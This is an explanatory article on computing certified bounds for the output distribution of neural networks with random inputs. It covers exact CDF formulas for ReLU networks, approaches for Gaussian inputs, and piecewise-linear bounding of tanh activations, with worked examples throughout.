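# Certified bounds on the output distribution of neural networks under random inputs

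## What does it mean to bound the output distribution of a neural network?

A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers into one or more numbers. After training, the function stays the same, so a given input always produces the same output. But the inputs are often uncertain, for example because a sensor adds noise to its reading or because someone fills in a missing value with a guess. If a probability distribution describes that uncertainty, the output has a probability distribution too. Bounding the output distribution means computing two curves and proving that the curve of the true distribution lies between them.

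*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla et al., 2025) presents a method that produces such curves over the full range of the output. This work is related to probabilistic verification, which *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes as proving statements about a network's output distribution, given a distribution of its inputs.

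### The network, its random input and the output CDF

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function σ to every component, which gives σ(Wx + b). The ReLU activation, max(0, x), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The last layer often has no activation. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay constant.

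Only the input X is random. Kofnov and colleagues assume that X has a density φ on a box, meaning that every input variable has a lowest and a highest possible value. The probability that X falls into some part of the box is the integral of φ over that part. The density can be uniform, meaning constant over the box, or it can make some inputs more likely than others.

For a network f with a single output, the output CDF (cumulative distribution function) is the probability that the output is at most y:

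F(y) = P(f(X) ≤ y) = ∫ φ(x) dx, where the integral runs over all x in the box with f(x) ≤ y.

F(y), the probability that f(x) ≤ y, goes from 0 to 1 as y grows and never decreases. If the output is a predicted braking distance in metres, F(40) is the probability that the prediction is 40 metres or less, and 1 − F(40) is the probability that it is more. The set of inputs with f(x) ≤ y can have a very complicated shape when the network has many neurons, though in a ReLU network it consists of pieces with flat faces.

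A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to follow by hand:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

At most one of the two terms is above zero, so f(x1, x2) equals |x1 − x2|, the distance between the two inputs. (Kofnov and colleagues use the same identity to build absolute values out of ReLUs.) Let both inputs be independent and uniform on [0, 1], so that φ equals 1 everywhere on the unit square. The output CDF is then

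F(y) = 2y − y² for y between 0 and 1,

with F(y) = 0 below that range and 1 above it. The two inputs lie within 0.1 of each other with probability 0.19, within 0.5 with probability 0.75, and within 0.9 with probability 0.99.

This curve is smooth between 0 and 1, but the output CDF of a ReLU network can also have jumps. For example, the one-neuron network ReLU(2x − 1), with x uniform on [0, 1], outputs exactly zero for every x up to 1/2, so its output is zero with probability 1/2. A single output value with positive probability is called an atom, and the CDF jumps there. In this case, F is 0 for negative y, jumps to 1/2 at y = 0, and then rises along (1 + y)/2 until it reaches 1. An atom arises when a ReLU network is constant on a region of inputs that has positive probability. The distance network has no atoms, because it outputs zero only on the line x1 = x2, which has no area.

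One reason to work with the CDF is that it always exists, even when the output distribution has atoms (single values with positive probability). No ordinary density can describe an output that takes a single value half of the time. ReLU networks regularly flatten whole regions of the input space, so *Piecewise Linear Transformation* (Krapf, Hagn and colleagues, 2024), which computes output densities, generalises the notion of a density.

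### Neighbouring questions

Most work on verifying neural networks concerns the worst case, meaning whether the output satisfies some condition for every input in a given set. For the distance network, the claim "the output is at most 0.9 on the whole unit square" is false because the input (1, 0) violates it. The output CDF also gives the probability of a violation, which is 0.01 because F(0.9) = 0.99. A worst-case check would give the same result if that probability were one half. However, a low probability of violation offers no protection against an adversary who picks the input.

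Worst-case verification is the more mature field. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the seventh edition of its annual competition, in which the organisers run every tool on standard hardware with standard file formats. Kofnov and colleagues call this literature "not directly related" to their work because it deals with inputs that are not random. The two fields do address different questions, but they share tools. Kofnov and colleagues' own method relies on interval bound propagation, a worst-case technique that passes a range of values through each layer, and Boetius and colleagues build their probability bounds on worst-case verifiers.

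Random inputs also differ from random weights. In a Bayesian neural network, the weights follow a probability distribution, so the function f is itself random. This distribution represents doubt about the model (epistemic uncertainty) rather than noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty). Boetius and colleagues exclude such networks because a network typically has vastly more weights than inputs, so the distribution to reason about has far more dimensions.

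The output CDF is also different from a model's own confidence. Classifiers commonly end in a softmax, which turns the class scores into positive numbers that sum to one. People tend to read these numbers as probabilities, although Krapf and colleagues cite earlier findings that they are not a valid measure of confidence. The softmax value is a fixed function of one input and doesn't account for uncertainty in that input. However, it can be treated as the output, and one can then ask how likely the winning class's softmax value is to drop below 0.5 under sensor noise. Neither the softmax value nor the output CDF measures accuracy, and a badly trained network has both.

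### Why someone wants the whole curve

An operator with one fixed alarm threshold needs only the probability that the output crosses it, and many verifiers bound just that probability. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, check whether P(f(X) > 0) reaches a required level, and they show how to put other linear conditions in this form by folding them into the last layer. This probability equals 1 − F(0), where F is the output CDF, so it depends on the CDF at a single point.

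Bounds on all of F are useful when nobody knows the threshold in advance or when several users have different thresholds, because they cover every threshold without a new computation. A mean and a variance are not enough, since a Gaussian and a uniform distribution can share both and still differ substantially in shape, as Krapf and colleagues remark. In the slides for their Vancouver presentation, Kofnov and colleagues list risk quantification first among the reasons to characterise the output distribution.

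Noise is the most obvious source of random inputs. In one experiment, Kofnov and colleagues took 73 test cases from a diabetes dataset, picked one feature of each at random, and added Gaussian noise to it with the same standard deviation as that feature across the test set. Each case then has a distribution of possible predictions instead of a single prediction.

Missing data also lead to this problem. Krapf and colleagues marked a quarter or a half of the values of important features as uncertain and treated them as missing. They used a standard imputation method to generate several plausible replacements for each value, then smoothed these into a continuous distribution. Filling in a single value would give one prediction without showing how often other plausible values would change it. They mention cyber threat data as a case where this matters, because many values are missing and real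 attacks are rare.

### Estimates, confidence statements and certified bands

Statements about F differ in how much they guarantee. The weakest is an estimate without an error bound. For example, Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, carry Gaussian and Cauchy uncertainty through a network by treating it as locally linear. Approximations of this kind may be very good, but the result alone does not show how good. The output of the distance network has mean 1/3 and variance 1/18. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives F(0.1) as about 0.16, when the true value is 0.19, and assigns about 8 percent of the probability to negative distances. The error is easy to spot in such a small example, but for a large network there is usually no formula to compare against.

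A confidence statement limits the error, but the limit may fail with a small, known probability. It usually comes from sampling, which means drawing random inputs, running the network on them and counting the outputs. A 99 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that misses the true value in at most 1 percent of repetitions, and we cannot tell whether a particular interval is one of the misses. Wang and Tsiotras note that sampling works for arbitrary networks and that higher confidence requires more samples. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, look for regions of inputs on which a given output property holds, and accept high-confidence guarantees because provable methods do not scale.

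A certified band is a lower curve L and an upper curve U together with a proof that

L(y) ≤ F(y) ≤ U(y) for every y.

The word "exact" in the title of Kofnov and colleagues' paper refers to this guarantee. The two curves need not equal F or even be CDFs, since L may level off below 1 and U may start above 0.

We can bound a probability with certainty without knowing its exact value, as the distance network shows. We can divide the unit square into nine equal squares. In the three squares along the diagonal x1 = x2, the inputs differ by at most 1/3. In the two far corner squares, where one input is small and the other large, they differ by at least 1/3, with equality at only one point in each square. Hence F(1/3) is at least 3/9 and at most 7/9. The true value is 5/9. The argument uses no random draws, so an unlucky draw cannot make the bounds wrong. The bounds are loose, however, and a certified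 band can be too loose to be useful. For example, L = 0 and U = 1 form a valid band for any network but give no information about its output distribution.

The guarantee also assumes that the input density φ is correct and that the inputs lie in a box. If the real noise has heavier tails than φ, the band bounds the wrong output distribution. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no box contains all of it. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from a bounded region that holds, for example, more than 99.999 percent of the probability. A careful bound then has to account for the probability outside that region.

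Proofs usually assume exact real arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds at every step. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) constructed networks that detect and exploit the order and precision of floating-point operations in their environment. These networks misled every verifier they tested. Because the networks were built to deceive, the result shows that a proof about the ideal network can fail for the deployed one, but not how often this happens with ordinary networks. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that their probability computations do not account for rounding errors, though they think their method could be extended to do so.

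### Sound and complete

In verification, a method is sound if it never certifies something false, and complete if it settles every instance in finite time. Boetius and colleagues call methods "probably sound" if their proofs are valid only with a certain probability, so confidence statements do not count as sound in the strict sense.

Interval bound propagation is sound but incomplete, as the distance network shows. With both inputs between 0 and 1, the differences x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 each lie between −1 and 1. Each ReLU's output therefore lies between 0 and 1, and the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct, but the true maximum is 1 because the two ReLUs are never positive together, a dependence that interval propagation ignores. The method therefore can't prove that the output always stays below 1.5, even though it does. Splitting the input box into smaller parts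 and bounding each one separately gradually tightens the bounds, and this is the usual way to make an incomplete method complete.

Bounds on a probability can also fail to settle a claim that holds with equality. In the running example, F(0.5) is exactly 0.75, so lower bounds that approach 0.75 without reaching it would never prove that F(0.5) is at least 0.75. Boetius and colleagues exclude such ties in their proof of completeness. They consider the restriction mild because an arbitrarily small shift of the threshold removes the tie.

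Convergence is the natural counterpart of completeness for a certified band, since a band gives no yes-or-no verdict. It means that, with enough computation, the gap between L and U shrinks below any tolerance. Kofnov and colleagues prove this for every y at which F is continuous, which excludes the atoms. For a ReLU network whose input density is piecewise polynomial, they compute F exactly, so L and U coincide.

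## How is the exact distribution of a ReLU network computed?

The output CDF F(y) is the integral of the input density φ over all inputs x with f(x) ≤ y. For a ReLU network, the input space consists of activation regions, and on each region the network is a single affine function (a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs). These regions divide the set of inputs with f(x) ≤ y into pieces with flat faces. If φ is a polynomial on each piece, the integral over each piece has an explicit formula, and these integrals add up to F(y). Kofnov and colleagues prove this in Theorem 3.8.

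### The formula and its steps

The theorem applies to a ReLU network on a box with a piecewise polynomial input density. This means that we can divide the box into finitely many simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) so that φ is a polynomial inside each of them. The density may jump where two simplices meet, because their common border has no volume. The output CDF is then

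F(y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∫ φᵢ(x) dx, where each integral is over Rᵢⱼ = Cⱼ ∩ kᵢ ∩ {x : cⱼ + Vⱼx ≤ y}.

The index j runs over the activation regions and i over the simplices of the density. The computation has six steps:

1. Find the activation regions Cⱼ and the affine function cⱼ + Vⱼx that equals the network on each of them.
2. Intersect every region Cⱼ with every simplex kᵢ. On the overlap the network is affine and the density is the polynomial φᵢ.
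3. Keep the part of the overlap where cⱼ + Vⱼx is at most y. Since the function is affine, this is a straight cut. The result is the piece Rᵢⱼ.
4. Split Rᵢⱼ into simplices Tᵢⱼₛ, numbered by s. Kofnov and colleagues use a standard method for this, the Delaunay triangulation.
5. Integrate φᵢ over each simplex Tᵢⱼₛ.
6. Add up all the integrals.

Step 3 also handles atoms. On a region where the network is constant, Vⱼ is zero and the condition becomes cⱼ ≤ y, so the region's entire probability enters the sum at once when y reaches cⱼ. For a network with several outputs, step 3 makes one cut per output, and the sum is the probability that no output exceeds its threshold.

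### Finding the activation regions

A hidden neuron switches between inactive and active where its pre-activation, the value that enters the ReLU, is zero. For a neuron in the first layer, this boundary is a straight line if there are two inputs and a hyperplane if there are more. A neuron in a deeper layer receives values that are piecewise affine, so its boundary bends where it crosses the boundary of an earlier neuron. Together, the boundaries divide the box into activation regions.

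The most direct algorithm adds one neuron at a time and checks which existing regions the new boundary cuts. Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, points out that with D inputs, this algorithm computes the same new vertex on an interior edge 2^(D−1) times, because that many regions share the edge. Berzins's method works with vertices and edges instead of regions, and Kofnov and colleagues use it for step 1.

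A neuron with pre-activation x1 − x2 − 1/2 on the unit square shows how edge subdivision works. At the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), the pre-activation equals −1/2, 1/2, −1/2 and −3/2. Its sign changes along the bottom and right edges, so the neuron's boundary crosses both. Linear interpolation between the corner values puts the crossings at (1/2, 0) and (1, 1/2). These points become new vertices, and each splits its edge in two. A new edge joins them and divides the square into a triangle and a pentagon. The algorithm repeats this for every neuron in every layer.

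With more than two inputs, it is harder to tell which new vertices to join. Berzins uses sign vectors, which record whether each neuron's pre-activation is positive, negative or zero on a given vertex or edge. An edge's sign vector has a zero for each boundary the edge lies on. Replacing one of these zeros with a plus or a minus gives the sign vector of an adjoining two-dimensional face. A new edge joins two new vertices if they lie on the same face. Replacing the remaining zeros in the same way eventually leads to the full regions that Theorem 3.8 requires. According to Berzins, recovering the regions takes considerable extra time and memory.

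The signs also determine the affine function that the network computes on a region. To find it, we replace the output of each inactive neuron with zero, drop the ReLU from each active one, and multiply out the remaining matrices. In the distance network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), only the first neuron is active when x1 > x2, so the network reduces to x1 − x2.

In theory, the running time of edge subdivision is proportional to the number of vertices, which is the best possible order because the algorithm has to output every vertex. Berzins processed millions of cells in seconds on a consumer graphics card. However, the number of cells grows so quickly with the number of inputs that Berzins considers the method impractical for more than eight inputs. The method also assumes that no more than D boundaries meet at any point, which holds for almost every network. The distance network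 is an exception, because both of its neurons have the boundary x1 = x2, and this line runs through two corners of the square, but we can still find its regions by hand.

### The distance network at y = 1/2

The line x1 = x2 divides the unit square into two triangular regions. The cut at y = 1/2 removes one corner from each:

| Region | Vertices | Network equals | Corner removed by the cut | Piece that remains |
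|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the diagonal | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) | x1 − x2 | (1/2, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1/2) | (0, 0), (1/2, 0), (1, 1/2), (1, 1) |
| Above the diagonal | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | x2 − x1 | (0, 1/2), (0, 1), (1/2, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1/2), (1/2, 1), (1, 1) |

Theorem 3.8 also requires simplices on which the density is a polynomial. The square is not a simplex, so we have to split it even for a uniform density. It is simplest to split it along the same diagonal, so that the simplices are the same as the regions. The double sum then has four terms, but two are zero because their region and simplex share only the diagonal, which has no area.

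With uniform inputs, φ equals 1 and each integral is an area. Each region has area 1/2 and loses a corner of area 1/8, so each remaining piece has area 3/8. The sum is 3/4, which agrees with the formula F(y) = 2y − y² for this network.

Each term of the sum is the joint probability that the input lies in a given region and the output is at most y. In their proof, Kofnov and colleagues misleadingly write these terms as conditional probabilities. Given that the input lies below the diagonal, the output is at most 1/2 with probability 3/4, and the same holds above the diagonal. Adding these conditional probabilities would give 3/2. The integrals in the theorem are the joint probabilities, 3/8 each, which add up to the correct value of 3/4.

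### Integrating a polynomial over a simplex

If large inputs are more likely, for example with the density φ(x1, x2) = 4·x1·x2, areas are no longer enough. Kofnov and colleagues use a formula from Lasserre (2019), in *Simple formula for integration of polynomials on a simplex*. It starts from the standard simplex, which contains all points whose coordinates are nonnegative and add up to at most 1. For a product of powers in n variables with exponents a1, …, an and total degree t = a1 + … + an, the integral over the standard simplex is

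∫ x1^a1 · … · xn^an dx = a1! · … · an! / (n + t)!

In two dimensions, the integral of x1·x2 is therefore 1/24 and the integral of x1² is 2/24. A general polynomial is a weighted sum of such terms, so we multiply each term's integral by its coefficient and add. Lasserre gives an equivalent formula that groups the polynomial's terms by degree, modifies each group, and evaluates it at a single point of the simplex.

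The proof uses simplices of different sizes. Let h(s) be the integral of the same product over all points with nonnegative coordinates that add up to at most s. Stretching the simplex by a factor s multiplies the integral by s^(n+t), so h(s) = s^(n+t)·h(1). Multiplying h(s) by e^(−s) and integrating over s from zero to infinity therefore gives (n + t)!·h(1). Swapping the order of integration turns the same quantity into a product of integrals, one for each variable, which equal a1!, …, an!. Dividing by (n + t)! gives the formula.

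An affine change of variables maps the standard simplex onto any other simplex. The integrand remains a polynomial of the same degree, and the integral is multiplied by the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, which accounts for the change in volume.

To compute F(1/2) for the density 4·x1·x2, we split the piece below the line x1 = x2 along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1/2) into two triangles, A and B.

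Triangle A has the vertices (0, 0), (1/2, 0) and (1, 1/2). Setting x1 = u/2 + v and x2 = v/2 maps the standard triangle onto it, with a volume factor of 1/4. The density becomes uv + 2v², and its integral over A is

1/4 · (1/24 + 2 · 2/24) = 5/96.

Triangle B has the vertices (0, 0), (1, 1/2) and (1, 1). Here x1 = u + v and x2 = u/2 + v, with a volume factor of 1/2. The density becomes 2u² + 6uv + 4v², and its integral over B is

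1/2 · (2 · 2/24 + 6/24 + 4 · 2/24) = 36/96.

Together they give 41/96. The density doesn't change when x1 and x2 swap places, so the piece above the diagonal contributes the same amount, and F(1/2) = 41/48, or about 0.854. This is more than the 0.75 for uniform inputs because the new density puts more weight on inputs near (1, 1), where the two values can't differ much.

The same calculation for a general y between 0 and 1 gives F(y) = 1 − (1 − y)³(1 + y/3). For any network and density covered by the theorem, F is a piecewise polynomial in y. Its formula can change only where y equals the output's value at a vertex of one of the overlaps from step 2, because the cut changes the shape of a piece only at those values.

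### The Iris example

Kofnov and colleagues applied the method to a small classifier for the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of 150 flowers from three species. The network has two inputs, the length and width of a flower's sepals, both rescaled to between 0 and 1. The inputs pass through three ReLU layers of 12 neurons each, then a linear layer with one output per species. They computed the CDF of the Setosa output before the softmax, so the output can be negative.

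They gave the two inputs Beta distributions, common distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters (2, 2) for the length and (3, 2) for the width. Their densities are 6x(1 − x) and 12x²(1 − x). If the inputs are independent, the joint density is the product of the two, a single polynomial of degree five on the whole square, so the theorem applies without approximating the density. The 12 lines from the first layer can divide the square into up to 79 regions, and the later layers divide these further.

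The paper evaluates F at 100 points over a range chosen by interval bound propagation. This range can be too wide, so some points may be wasted. For the distance network, about half would fall where F is already 1.

The exact curve and a curve estimated from 100,000 random samples coincide in the paper's plot. This is good evidence that the implementation works, but a probability estimated from that many samples has a standard error of up to 0.0016, so an error much smaller than that would not show. An output density approximated from the computed CDF values also followed a histogram of the samples more closely than a kernel density estimate did, which is a standard way of smoothing samples into a density.

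### Gaussian inputs

Theorem 3.8 doesn't cover Gaussian inputs, which are unbounded and have a non-polynomial density. In *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, Chaudhari and Moura (2025) study inputs that follow a mixture of Gaussians, whose density is a weighted sum of K Gaussian densities with weights αₖ, means μₖ and covariance matrices Σₖ. Such mixtures can approximate a wide range of distributions.

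They identify each region by its activation pattern, which lists the hidden neurons that are active. For a fixed pattern, we can write the pre-activations of all hidden neurons as one affine function Cx + d of the input. An input produces the pattern exactly when each entry of Cx + d has the sign that the pattern prescribes. If x is Gaussian, Cx + d is Gaussian too. The vectors with a prescribed sign in every coordinate form an orthant, which in two dimensions is one of the four quadrants. The probability of the pattern is therefore

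Σₖ αₖ · P(Zₖ lies in the orthant), where Zₖ is Gaussian with mean Cμₖ + d and covariance CΣₖCᵀ.

This replaces an integral over an irregular region with an integral over an orthant, a problem that statisticians have studied extensively.

For the distance network with two independent standard normal inputs, each of the two patterns has probability 1/2. The output is |x1 − x2|, where x1 − x2 is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. So F(y) = 2Φ(y/√2) − 1 for y ≥ 0, where Φ is the standard normal CDF, and F(1/2) is about 0.276.

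Chaudhari and Moura conclude that the output follows a mixture of truncated Gaussians. A truncated Gaussian has a Gaussian density inside some region and zero density outside it. This description always fits the inputs within an activation region, but it fits the outputs only in some cases. If the network has fewer outputs than inputs, many inputs can give the same output, which can change the shape of the density. One example is ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) with independent standard normal inputs. When both inputs are positive, the output is x1 + x2. A Gaussian with mean zero, truncated to positive values, has its highest density at zero, but the contribution of this region falls to zero there because only inputs near (0, 0) give a very small sum. Chaudhari and Moura's formula for the output density avoids this problem by integrating over the hidden pre-activations together with the output.

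The formula for the pattern probabilities is exact, but evaluating it usually requires numerical integration, because no general closed formula exists for the probability that several correlated Gaussian variables all have given signs. Chaudhari and Moura suggest ignoring the correlations, which turns the integral into a product of one-dimensional ones. They report that this approximation works reasonably well, but it has no error bound.

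Their formulas also assume that the covariance matrix of the pre-activations is invertible. They note that this assumption fails when there are more hidden neurons than inputs. It also fails for every network with at least two hidden layers, because for a fixed pattern the second layer's pre-activations are affine functions of the first layer's. The probabilities are still well defined, but computing them requires a smaller set of variables, which the paper also proposes.

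The authors tested the formulas on the moons dataset, two interlocking half-circles of points. The network had three hidden layers of four neurons, small enough that they could go through every activation pattern. With Gaussian noise around two test points, the computed CDFs closely matched estimates from one million samples. Some of these CDFs have jumps, which they attribute to truncation. But a jump requires an atom, a single value with positive probability, and truncation can only produce flat stretches or kinks in a CDF.

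A second test used a Gaussian mixture fitted to each class of the dataset. The formulas gave a false positive rate of 14.49 percent and a false negative rate of 8.76 percent, compared with 13.10 and 9.78 percent from sampling the dataset. The rates probably differ because the mixtures didn't describe the data perfectly.

For larger networks, the method searches for the most probable activation patterns instead of enumerating all of them. It fixes a neuron as active or inactive if the neuron is very likely to be in that state. In a handwritten-digit network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, the most inclusive setting tested found between 63 and 100 percent of the patterns that occurred in the test data, depending on the digit. Leaving out patterns can only lower the computed CDF, so an incomplete sum is still a valid lower bound if the remaining terms are exact.

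### Why exact does not mean cheap

Theorem 3.8 gives F(y) as a finite sum of explicit terms, but the number of terms can be enormous. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) compare several definitions of a region and find that even counting the regions is generally intractable. Their hardness proofs already apply to networks with one hidden layer.

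A single region can also take a lot of computation. Baldoni, Berline and colleagues (2008) point out in *How to Integrate a Polynomial over a Simplex* that the volume of a simplex is easy to compute from a determinant, but computing the volume of a general polytope, a solid with flat faces, is #P-hard when the dimension is part of the input. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Splitting the polytope into simplices (triangulation) does not avoid this difficulty, because the number of simplices can grow very quickly with the dimension. For example, the usual way of splitting an n-dimensional box uses one simplex for each ordering of the coordinates. That makes 2 for a square, 6 for a cube and 40,320 in eight dimensions, although other splits need fewer.

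The difficulty of the integration also depends on the degree of the density. Baldoni and colleagues prove that integrating a polynomial over a simplex takes polynomial time if the degree is fixed, but is NP-hard if the degree can vary. For independent inputs, the degree of the joint density usually grows with the number of inputs. Ten independent Beta(2, 2) inputs give a polynomial of degree 20, which can have about 30 million terms after the change of variables in step 5. Lasserre's formula makes each term easy to integrate, but doesn't reduce the number of terms. *Software for Exact Integration of Polynomials over Polyhedra* (2011) describes another approach using powers of weighted sums of the variables. For most such powers, the integral over a simplex is a short sum with one term per vertex.

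Steps 1 and 2 don't depend on y, but the cuts, triangulations and integrals also have to be repeated for every value of y. Checking the vertices of each piece first saves time, because an affine function takes its largest and smallest values there. If the output is at most y at every vertex, the whole piece counts, and if it is above y at every vertex, the piece contributes nothing. Only the remaining pieces need a cut.

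If the weights, the threshold and the coefficients of the density are all fractions, then F(y) is also a fraction, as with 3/4 and 41/48 above. A program could therefore compute it without rounding, but the fractions involved may become very long. Berzins's implementation uses ordinary floating-point numbers. In tests on a network with four layers of ten neurons, some pre-activations that should have been exactly zero at a vertex were off by up to about one ten-millionth of the width of the input box. Errors of this size hardly matter on a plot, but a strict guarantee would have to include a bound on them.

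## How are other activations and input densities bracketed?

The exact computation of the output CDF works for a ReLU network with a piecewise polynomial input density. A tanh network is not piecewise affine, and a Gaussian density is not piecewise polynomial. Kofnov and colleagues therefore enclose the network between two ReLU networks and the density between two piecewise polynomials, then apply the exact computation to these bounds.

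Their Theorem 3.11 deals with the network. Let f be a network with continuous, non-decreasing activations on a box of inputs. For every tolerance ε > 0 there are two ReLU networks, f_low and f_up, such that

f(x) − ε < f_low(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ f_up(x) < f(x) + ε for every x in the box.

We call f_low and f_up bounding networks. The proof constructs them by enclosing each activation function between two piecewise linear functions, then connecting these from layer to layer. Convolutional networks need no separate treatment, because a convolution also multiplies its input by a matrix, one with many zeros and repeated entries.

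### The range of each neuron

The straight pieces only have to enclose the activation over the values that can enter the neuron. Interval bound propagation gives a range guaranteed to contain these values. Kofnov and colleagues take the technique from *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), which used it to train provably robust networks.

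Suppose a neuron receives z = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ, and each hᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. A positive weight makes z largest at uᵢ and a negative weight makes it largest at lᵢ, so

largest z = b + Σ wᵢuᵢ (over positive weights) + Σ wᵢlᵢ (over negative weights).

Swapping lᵢ and uᵢ gives the smallest z. If the activation σ is increasing, its output lies between σ(smallest z) and σ(largest z), and these two values are the input bounds for the next layer.

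For example, let z = x1 − 2·x2 + 1, with x1 between 0 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1/2. The largest value of z is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 and the smallest is 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives an equivalent calculation that uses the centre and radius of each interval. The centre passes through the layer like any input, while the radius is multiplied by the absolute values of the weights and the bias is left out. The new centre is 1/2 − 2 · 1/4 + 1 = 1 and the new radius is 1/2 + 2 · 1/4 = 1, which gives the same range from 0 to 2.

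For the distance network, this method gave a range twice as wide as the true one. Such excess width grows from layer to layer, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains. Solving an optimisation problem for each neuron can give tighter ranges but takes more computation. Either method can be used, because the bounding networks are valid with any range that contains all possible values.

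### Chords on one side, tangents on the other

Tanh and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−t)) are convex (curving upwards) for negative t and concave (curving downwards) for positive t. The algorithm splits each neuron's range at inflection points, such as t = 0 for these functions, and at kinks, so that the activation is convex, concave or linear on each part. It then divides each part into as many segments as the user chooses. It leaves the activation unchanged where it is linear, so a ReLU network is its own upper and lower bounding network.

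A chord, the straight line between two points of a curve, lies above a convex curve and below a concave one. Tangents do the opposite:

| Shape of the segment | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Two chords | Two tangents |
| Concave | Two tangents | Two chords |

Let the segment run from a to b, with midpoint m = (a + b)/2. The two chords meet on the curve at m:

- σ(a) + (t − a) · (σ(m) − σ(a)) / (m − a) for t between a and m
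- σ(m) + (t − m) · (σ(b) − σ(m)) / (b − m) for t between m and b

The two tangents touch the curve at the ends of the segment:

- σ(a) + σ′(a) · (t − a) for t between a and p
- σ(b) + σ′(b) · (t − b) for t between p and b

They meet at the point

p = [σ(a) − σ(b) − a·σ′(a) + b·σ′(b)] / [σ′(b) − σ′(a)].

At a kink, σ′ stands for the slope on the side that belongs to the segment.

Many verifiers use coarser bounds, with one line above the activation and one below. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) describes this as the most efficient and most widely adopted choice, though it notes that several pieces are possible. A single line can't follow a curve closely over a wide range, but Kofnov and colleagues can get as close as they like by using more segments.

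### One tanh neuron on [0, 2]

The neuron in the example above receives values between 0 and 2. If its activation is tanh, the function is concave over this whole range, so a single segment covers it. The curve runs from tanh(0) = 0, where its slope is 1, to tanh(2) ≈ 0.964, where its slope is about 0.071.

The tangent at 0 is the line t, and the tangent at 2 is 0.964 + 0.071 · (t − 2). They meet at p ≈ 0.885. For the lower bound, the two chords meet at the midpoint, t = 1, where tanh is about 0.762. The first chord has slope 0.762 and the second 0.964 − 0.762 ≈ 0.202.

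| t | Lower bound | tanh(t) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.381 | 0.462 | 0.500 |
| 0.885 | 0.674 | 0.709 | 0.885 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.893 |
| 1.5 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.929 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.964 |

The upper bound is furthest from tanh where the tangents meet, with a gap of about 0.176. The lower bound's largest gap is about 0.082, near t = 0.53.

A range that is too wide makes these gaps larger. If interval bound propagation had returned the range from 0 to 4 for the same neuron, a single segment would give an upper bound that exceeds tanh by up to 0.236. More segments would reduce the gap, but each adds ReLUs to the bounding network.

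### Writing the pieces as ReLUs

To turn a chain of straight pieces into a small ReLU network, we start from the value at the left end and add one ReLU for every change of slope. If the pieces start at t₀, t₁, …, and have slopes s₁, s₂, …, the function is

σ(t₀) + Σᵢ (sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁) · ReLU(t − tᵢ₋₁), with s₀ = 0.

Kofnov and colleagues write the size of each slope change inside the ReLU and its sign outside, which gives the same function. For the tanh neuron, the bounds become

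- upper: ReLU(t) − 0.929 · ReLU(t − 0.885)
- lower: 0.762 · ReLU(t) − 0.559 · ReLU(t − 1)

These formulas are valid bounds only on the range from 0 to 2. At t = 3, the lower formula gives about 1.17, although tanh never exceeds 1. An error in the range could therefore make the final band wrong.

*Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification* (2023) had already suggested dividing the input range, enclosing tanh between two piecewise-linear functions, and encoding these functions exactly with ReLUs. Kofnov and colleagues use this idea to replace a whole network with two ReLU networks whose output distributions they can compute.

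The replacement makes the layers wider but doesn't add any, because the coefficients in front of the ReLUs merge with the weights of the next layer. Suppose a tanh neuron's range includes both positive and negative values, and the user asks for ten segments on each side of zero. The upper bound then has 20 chords on the convex side and 11 different tangents on the concave side, where neighbouring segments share the tangent at their common end. The neuron therefore becomes up to 31 ReLUs.

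### Connecting the layers

In a deeper layer, a neuron receives values that we know only through their own upper and lower bounds. The rule for combining them depends on the signs of the weights. For an upper bound on z = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ, a positive weight takes the upper bound of hᵢ and a negative weight takes the lower bound:

z_up = b + Σ wᵢ·hᵢ,up (over positive weights) + Σ wᵢ·hᵢ,low (over negative weights).

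For z_low, the two bounds swap places. This resembles interval bound propagation, except that the bounds are functions of the input x instead of fixed numbers. The neuron's output then lies between σ_low(z_low) and σ_up(z_up), where σ_low and σ_up are the piecewise-linear lower and upper bounds on the activation.

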